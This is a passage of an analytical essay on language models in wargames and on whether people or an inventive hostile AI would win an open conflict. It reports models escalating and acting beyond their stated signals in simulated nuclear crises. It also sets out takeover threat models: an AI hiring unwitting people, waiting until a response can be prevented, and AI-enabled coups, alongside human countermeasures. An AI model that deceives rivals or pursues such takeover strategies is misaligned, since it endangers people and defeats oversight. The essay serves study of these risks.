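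| Rules change | Agent that learns in 20 actions | Agent that learns in 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 180 | 190 |
| Every 40 actions | 100 | 150 |
| Every 20 actions | 0 | 100 |

Learning twice as fast adds only 10 points to an agent's score if the rules never change, but 100 if they change every 20 actions. If the faster agent takes 10 actions to notice each change and scores nothing in the meantime, it scores 10 points before the first change and none afterward, because it finishes learning each new set of rules just as the opponent replaces them.

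ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a player learns new rules but gives little information about whether the player notices that the rules have changed. New mechanics usually arrive with a new level, so a player knows when to start looking for them. Playing many games in a row doesn't test this either, since each one is plainly new. A better test would let a second player, at some penalty, secretly change what the keys do in the middle of a level, and would compare agents with people under the same conditions. Wargames that let players describe any action in words come closer, though their referees then have to decide what each new move achieves.

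## Language models in wargames, with fixed menus and free text

In a wargame, players make decisions for governments or commanders in an imagined crisis. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, divide wargames by how the players move. In some, players choose from a menu, and the rules fix what each choice does. In free-form wargames, players describe any action in words, and a referee decides what it achieves. Menus make results easy to count, but players can't add moves to them.

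Most early studies of language models in wargames used menus of actions. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations, choosing among 27 types of action that ranged from sending messages to launching nuclear weapons. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. The study compared tendencies more than skill, because nobody could say whose choices would have worked better.

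### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and then chose a signal and an action. The signal announced an intention, and the action could differ from the signal. The menu of actions had 30 steps, adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder, and ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on population centers.

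Payne could measure deception because signals were separate from actions. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it usually did more than it had signaled.

In 95% of the games, at least one side chose limited nuclear use or a step above it. Two of the higher steps are only threats, so the share of games with an actual strike may be slightly lower. Full-scale nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to full-scale war.

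Win rates depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. The figures below leave out the three games in which a model played a copy of itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and its opponents took advantage of this, but it escalated sharply when it faced defeat under a deadline. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a series of nuclear strikes on the last turn. This surprised Gemini, which had expected an all-out conventional attack, although the move had always been on the list of available moves, as Libratus's overbets had been in poker.

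The deadlines may not explain the whole reversal. Payne acknowledges that they came with particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the scenarios' other details. In one scenario with a deadline, the models were told that whichever side struck first would probably survive. The number of games is also small.

No model ever chose any of the menu's eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action the models chose was returning all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

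The scoring rules offer a simpler explanation. Each turn, the side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and gaining enough territory won the game. A large concession therefore lost territory, and the rules did not reward a small one. The rules also gave threats to destroy cities their full weight only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. The models did not have access to the numbers behind the menu, but they received the results of each turn and could learn from them.

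Other games suggest that such details matter. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defense, describes crisis games in which models kept finding ways to avoid escalation, even after one side received tactical nuclear weapons. Models began using nuclear weapons when the designers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

Jensen and colleagues also found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios as separate multiple-choice questions, and every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. Part of the difference is that Payne's 95% figure counts games rather than decisions. Those games averaged about 16 turns with two decisions each, so even a 2% chance per decision would produce nuclear use in nearly half of them, though that is still well below 95%.

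### What a menu leaves out

Payne's models could write anything in their public statements, but only the actions they chose from the menu changed control of territory. They could not bribe a general, ask a third country to mediate, or arrange a secret trade, as President Kennedy did in 1962 when he agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The study therefore tested escalation and deception with listed moves, and could not show whether any model would have invented a better way to resolve the crisis.

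In a small check, Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with an extra option, "None of the above," which let the model propose something else. Models chose this option in 40 of 136 responses. Most of the proposals combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. For 28 of the 40, at least one of two reviewers matched the proposal to the answer the same model had usually given before the option was added.

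This is weak evidence that models lack inventiveness. The listed options were broad categories, such as using conventional force, so an original attack could still have counted as a familiar answer. The models also had no opponent to surprise, and stronger models have since appeared.

### Snow Globe and later free-form games

Hogan and Brennen built Snow Globe, a free-form system in which language models can play every role, including the referee's, and people can take over any of them. The referee, a program called the control, describes a situation and asks each player, "What action or actions do you take in response?" It then uses a language model to combine their plans into a story of what happens next. Adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the model's instructions produces events that no player ordered, such as riots.

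In one test, the leaders of two invented countries disputed a province. Hogan and Brennen told some leaders to avoid war at all costs and others to pursue their aims even if that meant war. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two peaceful leaders, 4 of 20 with one of each, and 14 of 20 with two warlike ones. The instructions clearly affected the story, but this plausible pattern doesn't show that the referee judged any particular plan correctly. Hogan and Brennen call adjudication perhaps the most challenging part of such a system. When their referee did badly, it often invented plans the players had never made.

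Military organizations have since tried similar systems. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a November 2025 experiment that used AI in all parts of a wargame at once. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) covers another game that month, in which an off-the-shelf AI system played Russia against NATO defense attachés in an Arctic crisis. To test whether the system could credibly imitate a state, the institute guided its behavior with a model of Russian priorities and limits. Imitating an adversary can conflict with inventing new moves, as when General Kernan objected that Van Riper was playing out of character in Millennium Challenge.

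### Comparisons with human players

No published study seems to have scored both the novelty and the quality of free-text moves by AI systems and human players in the same wargame. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure part of this.

The US Air Force has compared plans made by AI tools with plans made by human staff. In the DASH-2 experiment, AI tools took about eight seconds to produce ten plans for striking a set of targets, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that not all the AI plans would have worked. In the later DASH-3, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the best AI tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans. This compares the best tool with human planners in general. The problem also had known aircraft, fuel limits and routes,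 and a plan could be viable without containing anything new.

*WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on questions about battlefield situations. People scored 79.9 and the best model scored 58.2. Because the questions were multiple-choice and the models are now old, these scores are little evidence of what current agents could invent.

Novelty has received less attention. *Large Language Models as Pokémon Battle Agents* (2025) had five models invent moves for a video game and another model rate the moves from 1 to 5. The highest average rating for originality was 3.33, but there were no human-invented moves for comparison. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) describes a program that writes plans for the enemy side and a rubric that scores them partly on how well they follow military doctrine. A good plan could therefore lose points for being new.

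### How a referee judges a move nobody has tried

A referee can judge a familiar move from experience or from tables of past results. When a move is new, the referee may have neither and must imagine how it would go, often relying mainly on the player's description. As a result, a move can succeed in the game just because it sounds plausible.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, tested 22 language models as referees of a role-playing game. The rules require a dice roll for risky actions. On average, the models let such actions succeed without a roll 3.6% of the time when the player stated them plainly, and 17% of the time when the player added reasoning that sounded good but was irrelevant, such as "Since the bricks have rough edges, I can climb up without difficulty." The models almost never demanded an unnecessary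 roll, though the study had fewer cases that could reveal this mistake. The study also didn't test how often the same arguments would fool human referees.

Fixed rules can reward confident claims too. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) studied 378 actions from nine runs of an exercise in which each player stated an action's chance of success and gave arguments for and against it. A roll of a 20-sided die then decided the outcome. Under the rules, a higher stated chance made the target easier to reach, and the balance of arguments could add as many as three points to the roll. Three extra points can raise the chance of success by 15 percentage points, even if the arguments are weak.

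Epstein also had models judge the same actions with the same dice rolls. When the models set the target themselves, they relied less on the player's stated odds, but on a second run they reversed 14% to 16% of their own outcomes. When they only adjusted the rulebook's target, they reversed 3% to 6%. A panel of four models changed 40 of the rulebook's results, but successes rose by only 8, so most of the changes did not show in the overall success rate.

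The panel members could have answered that they were unsure, but none ever did. This is worrying in a referee of new moves, because "not sure" will often be the right answer. Epstein had no correct rulings to compare with, so the study measures the referees' consistency, not their accuracy.

Even a fairly good referee can approve mostly bad moves if good ones are rare. Suppose 5 in 100 invented moves would work, and the referee approves 80% of those and 20% of the others. It approves 4 good moves and 19 bad ones, so only about one approved move in six would work. An AI system trained on this referee's approval might get better at persuading the referee without getting better at fighting.

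Referees can also reject moves that would succeed, much as NORAD's planners dropped their hijacked-airliner exercise partly because it seemed too unrealistic. A skeptical referee would have prevented some of the bad approvals in the example, but might also have rejected the few moves that made the exercise worth running.

### What a fair test would require

A fair test of how well people and AI agents can change a contest would have them play the same side of the same scenario, with equal time, information and tools. Both would face opponents who could respond and also change the contest partway through. The test would need several rounds, because a trick that works once may fail as soon as the other side understands it.

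The designers would need to write down far more about the imagined world than they told the players, and seal that record before play. The record might include who supplies the enemy's radios and how often guards search trucks. If a player then proposed tampering with the radios, the referees could check the plan against those facts instead of judging whether it sounded convincing. They could test some moves directly, for example by trying a cyberattack on a copy of the network.

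Someone would rewrite every move in the same plain style so that good writing gave no advantage, and would remove any sign of whether a person or a machine had proposed it. Several referees would separately judge each move more than once, and could say they did not know. The designers would also include moves they knew would fail, to test how easily the referees were fooled.

Novelty would need its own score. Before play, experts could list every action they expected, and a move would count as new only if it was not on the list. Nonsensical moves would pass this test, so a new move would earn credit only if it worked. Players would also need to be free to refuse to take part or pursue a different goal. Payne's scoring could not allow for this, because a side that stopped pursuing territory lost.

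The sealed facts would cover only what the designers had thought to write down. The most original moves would probably depend on other facts, and a referee would still have to guess at those.

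## Whether open conflict favors humans or a more inventive AI

Nobody has yet run a wargame that fairly compares how well people and AI systems invent new moves, so the case for either side rests mostly on argument. For a new move to succeed, a side has to think of it, foresee its effects, carry it out, and withstand the enemy's reply. In 1917 the German navy thought of a powerful move, unrestricted submarine warfare, forecast the sinkings correctly and carried them out, but then lost to convoys and American intervention.

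A move fails if any of its four steps fails, so being brilliant at one step may not help much. A side with an even chance at each step succeeds about 6% of the time, and always thinking of a good move would only double that. If its chance of thinking of a good move were 5% instead, always thinking of one would make it twenty times as likely to succeed. An inventive AI therefore gains most where good ideas are scarce and the other steps are easy.

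The human side would have AI too. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay from the time of the language model GPT-3, Barak and Edelman compare an AI that makes its own long-term plans with people who use AI for short jobs they can check, such as writing code or designing a bridge. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a company run entirely by AI. This is a better comparison than unaided people against machines, but it assumes that the AI engineers are loyal and almost as capable as the rival AI.

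### Thinking of the move

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks almost every real-world problem is a *rich domain*. A domain is rich if it has too many irregular possibilities for people to find all the best strategies by searching, and if they know nothing about it that rules out surprising results. Tic-tac-toe on paper is not rich, but a chess match between two people in a room is, because a player can annoy the opponent, bribe him with candy, drug him, switch pieces while he looks away, or sabotage the cameras to make him look like a cheater.

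Yudkowsky concludes that people should assign almost any superintelligence at least a one-in-three probability of being *cognitively uncontainable*, meaning that they could not list in advance the strategies it might use. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on a reference site about AI safety, explains that a system is usually uncontainable because it is more intelligent than the people trying to predict it. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play chess as well as Deep Blue. But a less capable system can also surprise people by searching possibilities they find hard to explore, as Eurisko did with its fleet of armored asteroids.

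Rich domains give both sides more options, and a human player could think of everything on Yudkowsky's chess list. In a zero-sum contest, a longer list favors whichever side finds the useful options first. An AI system has an advantage in that search because it can think faster than a person and its owner can run many copies at once. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay about the limits of prediction, imagines an AI equal to 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each working at 100 times human speed. No such AI exists, but AI systems have already invented mathematical constructions that experts had not found.

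Having more ideas doesn't help a side that can't tell which ones are good. In the invented example below, one idea in 100 would work, and each side can try only three. The checks in the second and third rows approve 80% of good ideas, along with some bad ones. Each figure is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

| How the side chooses | With 10 ideas | With 1,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3% | 3% |
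| With a check that approves 10% of bad ideas | 8% | 21% |
| With a check that approves 1% of bad ideas | 8% | 83% |

Having a hundred times as many ideas as its human opponents helps an AI a great deal if it can accurately judge which ones will work, but not at all if it picks among them at random.

### Foreseeing its effects

Barak and Edelman think superior intelligence gives less advantage the further ahead one has to plan. They cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance examinations. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.85 for chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees and 0.6 for mayors. If quick information processing were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average.

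Leaders' scores are weak evidence about AI. Voters and company boards also choose leaders for their charm and connections, so the scores don't show how much a far better planner would achieve. They also cover only the human range, while Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that AI will be far better than people in many fields.

Heninger and Johnson's argument from unpredictability is more convincing. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately extends useful forecasts by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain also makes some important human behavior unpredictable, which would make people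 harder to manipulate. They acknowledge that nobody knows how far chaos affects the brain as a whole.

Several readers replied that a clever planner would avoid plans that need such predictions. An expert pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. Israel's planners didn't have to predict where each member of Hezbollah would be in September 2024, because the members carried the pagers with them. Neither the planners nor anyone else could be nearly as sure of the political result. Unpredictability therefore limits how much an AI can gain from foresight, but it doesn't give people any more foresight.

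A long campaign can also consist of short steps, with a new plan after each one. An attacker who can repeatedly break into computers, for example, can do serious harm without a ten-year plan. This weakens Barak and Edelman's distinction between short-term and long-term AI, especially since they expect AI to surpass people at hacking.

Part of their case was that an AI system learns little from training if its only reward comes after a long series of actions. If each action has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 38,000 gets through 100 actions. This is still a difficulty for training by trial and error, but it no longer shows that AI systems can't handle long tasks. Language models learn a great deal from text before any such training, and the best agents can now work through games with hidden rules that take many actions.

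People can also make themselves harder to predict. Another of Heninger and Johnson's readers observed that a defender who checks and corrects often can cope with a more intelligent attacker, and can base some decisions on random numbers that the attacker can't influence. For example, if guards choose their patrol routes by rolling dice, an attacker can't predict which route they will take. The equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors is random for the same reason.

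Hunter and Bowen (2023) make another argument for a human advantage in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*. They argue that command in war requires *abduction*, reasoning from incomplete clues to their most likely explanation, whereas machine learning relies on *induction*, generalizing from many earlier cases. When an enemy's radios go silent, for example, an inductive system might find that most earlier silences came before a retreat. A commander might instead connect the silence with unusual motorcycle traffic and guess that the enemy has switched to couriers. Hunter and Bowen think that no amount of data or computing power can give machine learning this ability.

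Their argument was aimed at narrow systems, and much of it no longer applies to recent agents. In ARC-AGI-3, agents guess a game's hidden rules from a few observations, test the guesses and drop those that fail. Philosophers can reasonably dispute whether a language model performs abduction or only imitates people who did, but an opponent has to deal with a correct guess either way. An enemy can still plant false clues, such as motorcycle couriers carrying no messages. These would fool human commanders too, and no test has shown whether humans or AI would recover faster.

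### Carrying it out

Arbital also describes a stronger kind of uncontainability, in which people would not recognize a strategy as good even if they saw it in advance. Its example is a sketch of an air conditioner shown to someone in the 11th century, who would not know the facts needed to see why it works. The sketch alone would not be enough to build one, since a visitor from the 21st century would have no compressor, refrigerant or electricity. A clever visitor would choose something easier, such as gunpowder, whose ingredients Europeans could already get, but would still need other people to supply and prepare them.

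In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) center their case on the claim that risk depends more on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, than on intelligence. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools. An AI system likewise needs access to tools, money and institutions to become powerful. People can limit that access by giving each system only the permissions its task requires, making its actions reversible, and installing automatic cutoffs.

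Narayanan and Kapoor also think that games give a misleading picture of superhuman ability. Machines dominate chess largely because fast calculation matters so much in it, and a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the program. They expect few real tasks to be like this, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many limits on an AI system's power are external, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

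This argument holds up better than most of the others because it doesn't depend on the limitations of older models. Its weakness is that people may give the access away. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, but a government that is losing a war may not wait. They leave military AI out of their analysis because its capabilities are classified and its dynamics are unusual. If more kinds of work do become like chess, people may also keep the power to approve decisions without being able to judge them.

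Physical work also limits the value of thinking quickly. A weapons project might take 10 months of design and 20 months of construction. An AI that designs 100 times as fast finishes the design in about three days, but the project still takes just over 20 months. Attacks that use only software are the main exception, since an AI can design, test and launch them without a factory.

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence lacking physical means could get people to work for it by paying, persuading or deceiving them, until it no longer needed them. They also argue that people can predict the result without predicting its moves, just as an amateur can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without knowing how. But chess players start with equal pieces. A grandmaster with an extra queen and plenty of time can expect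 to beat a program that would otherwise win easily. The analogy therefore doesn't show how large a material disadvantage superior play could overcome.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a January 2026 essay on historical analogies, similarly argues that an agent better than people at planning, persuasion and coordination could take control of resources and institutions. Cortés's conquest of the Aztec capital in 1521 supports part of this. He had only about a thousand Spaniards, but tens of thousands of soldiers from peoples hostile to the Aztecs fought on his side, so a small force can largely make up for its size by gaining allies. But the record of such conflicts is mixed, and conquerors usually had better weapons or more allies as well as better plans.

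Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. They criticize tests in which people only had to say what they believed or give up a £20 bonus, because these reveal little about whether people could be persuaded to do something dangerous. But a recruiter may not have to persuade anyone to knowingly do something dangerous. An AI with a bank account could hire people online, as Russia has, to carry packages without knowing what is in them. Such recruits can start a fire, but they are a poor substitute for the engineers and suppliers who keep a chip factory running.

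### Withstanding the reply

Lindsay's warning that enemies will answer military AI by changing the contest also appears in his work with the economist Avi Goldfarb. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) add that enemies will attack human judgment, because AI depends on people to decide what is worth doing. An enemy could spread disinformation, divide an alliance, or place its forces where attacking them would be morally controversial. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) therefore expect in *Prediction and Judgment* that AI will make people more important in war and that conflicts will remain uncertain and controversial.

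Their argument still applies well to armies that use AI as a tool. An open-ended agent pursuing its own goal is different, since it would have no voters or allies to divide and would not need people to tell it what to want. Its human enemies would still have those weaknesses. An inventive AI could also be the side that changes the contest, so such changes do not necessarily favor people.

*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument about robustness, which here means coping with events that nobody foresaw. The term *Knightian uncertainty* comes from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with measurable odds from uncertainty that nobody can quantify. Machine learning usually follows a method the paper calls anticipate-and-train, in which developers collect the problems they expect, train a system on them,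 and release it. This training treats the world as fixed, so the system may become worse at handling anything outside that world.

Evolution produces many kinds of organism, and later events eliminate some of them. The survivors can sometimes do well in conditions they have never faced, as zebra mussels from Europe did when they spread quickly through North America's Great Lakes in the late 1980s. Lehman and colleagues recommend a similar method for AI, which they call diversify-and-filter. The method requires variety, and a million copies of one model may provide very little. If ten guards think independently and each has an even chance of missing a trick, all ten will miss it only about once in a thousand times. Ten identical copies looking at the same evidence might all miss it half the time.

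Human societies have more of this variety, with many governments, companies and professions trying different responses at once. But AI developers could acquire it too, by running different models or training copies to disagree. Lehman and colleagues say that nothing prevents machine learning from using such methods, and that the failures of current models keep changing. The main concern of their recent paper still stands, because the hidden rules that agents have mastered so far stayed fixed.

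The AI's dependence on hardware is a more immediate weakness. The strongest models run on large numbers of specialized chips in buildings that need electricity and cooling. People who discover a hostile system can try to cut off its power, block its accounts and remove its access, but they have to find every copy that matters and be willing to lose the services that run on the same machines. A hostile system would have reason to wait until it could prevent any response, because an attack that did only limited damage would alert everyone.

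### Refusing to work for a machine

Non-cooperation works only against an opponent that needs something the resisters can withhold. Today's AI depends on many workers, including miners, chipmakers, electricians and the people who repair data centers. If enough of them recognized a hostile AI and acted together, they could probably keep it from operating for long. But they might not agree that it was hostile, and many people might depend on it for their own work. They might also run out of money first, as the resisting side did in the Ruhr.

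A ruler who controls AI may be harder to resist than an AI acting alone, because the ruler already has police, money and legal authority. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI itself. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could use AI systems loyal only to its leader to replace officials and soldiers who might refuse illegal orders. Developers could also build secret loyalties into AI systems, or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

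Suppose a ruler falls if more than a third of policing and administrative work stops. When people do all of that work, a strike by 40% of them brings the ruler down. If AI does 70% of it, a strike by every remaining worker stops only 30%, and the ruler survives. Machines that never refuse would also break the chain in which one officer's refusal encourages the next.

A ruler who has automated 99% of the work may still depend on a few thousand technicians to keep the machines running, as Serbia depended on the coal miners of Kolubara. Those technicians would have enormous influence, but a ruler could pay, watch or threaten them much more easily than a whole population. Refusal to cooperate would then depend less on the courage of crowds than on the loyalty of a small, well-paid group, like the few men in La Boétie's account who profit from a tyrant's favor.

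This protection can weaken without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to take part. As AI replaces workers, creators and officials, that need declines, even if each replacement seems sensible at the time. For instance, a government that gets little of its revenue from workers has less to fear from a strike or a tax boycott.

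Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which compares AI with oil in countries where rulers can live on oil revenue and neglect their citizens' education and welfare. If AI produces most of a country's wealth, its leaders may have little economic reason to invest in people. This isn't inevitable, since Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. But Norway already had strong democratic institutions when the oil money arrived, so its example is encouraging mainly for countries that secure people's rights before AI replaces their labor.

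Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain necessary, because automation creates new kinds of work and someone has to specify what AI should do and supervise it. That may be true of businesses that want reliable products. It is less reassuring when a ruler wants to avoid depending on supervisors, and it does not apply to an AI working against its supervisors.

AI systems gaining power doesn't necessarily mean that people lose it. Bales treats this as a separate question in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, and notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a loss of democratic control. Laws and technical design could preserve some of the protection that reluctant officials now provide. Davidson and coauthors recommend that developers build AI systems to refuse to help with coups. A police force of such systems might obey the law more reliably than a human one, but only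 if the ruler can't retrain or replace them.

### Who has the advantage at each step

The judgments below concern people with good AI tools facing a hostile AI that has no government behind it.

| Step | Advantage in late 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking of a move | The AI, if it is more capable than the tools that people can trust | Equally inventive tools that reliably serve the defenders |
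| Foreseeing its effects | The AI for short, testable moves, neither side for distant political results | Better simulations, or defenders who deliberately make themselves harder to predict |
| Carrying it out | People, except in attacks made entirely through software | Automated factories and robots, or many people willing to work for the AI |
| Withstanding the reply | People, if they discover the attack in time and can act together | An attack that makes a reply impossible, or heavy dependence on the AI |

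People have the advantage at the last two steps because they control most of the labor, machines and energy, not because the conflict is open. They could lose this advantage gradually through ordinary business decisions, without any inventive attack. As that happened, an AI's advantage in finding moves would matter more, because fewer of its ideas would fail for lack of someone to carry them out.

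A government that controls advanced AI already combines the advantages of humans and AI. It can use the AI to search for new moves and its own soldiers, factories and money to carry them out. Its citizens may not have the same tools, though its rivals may.
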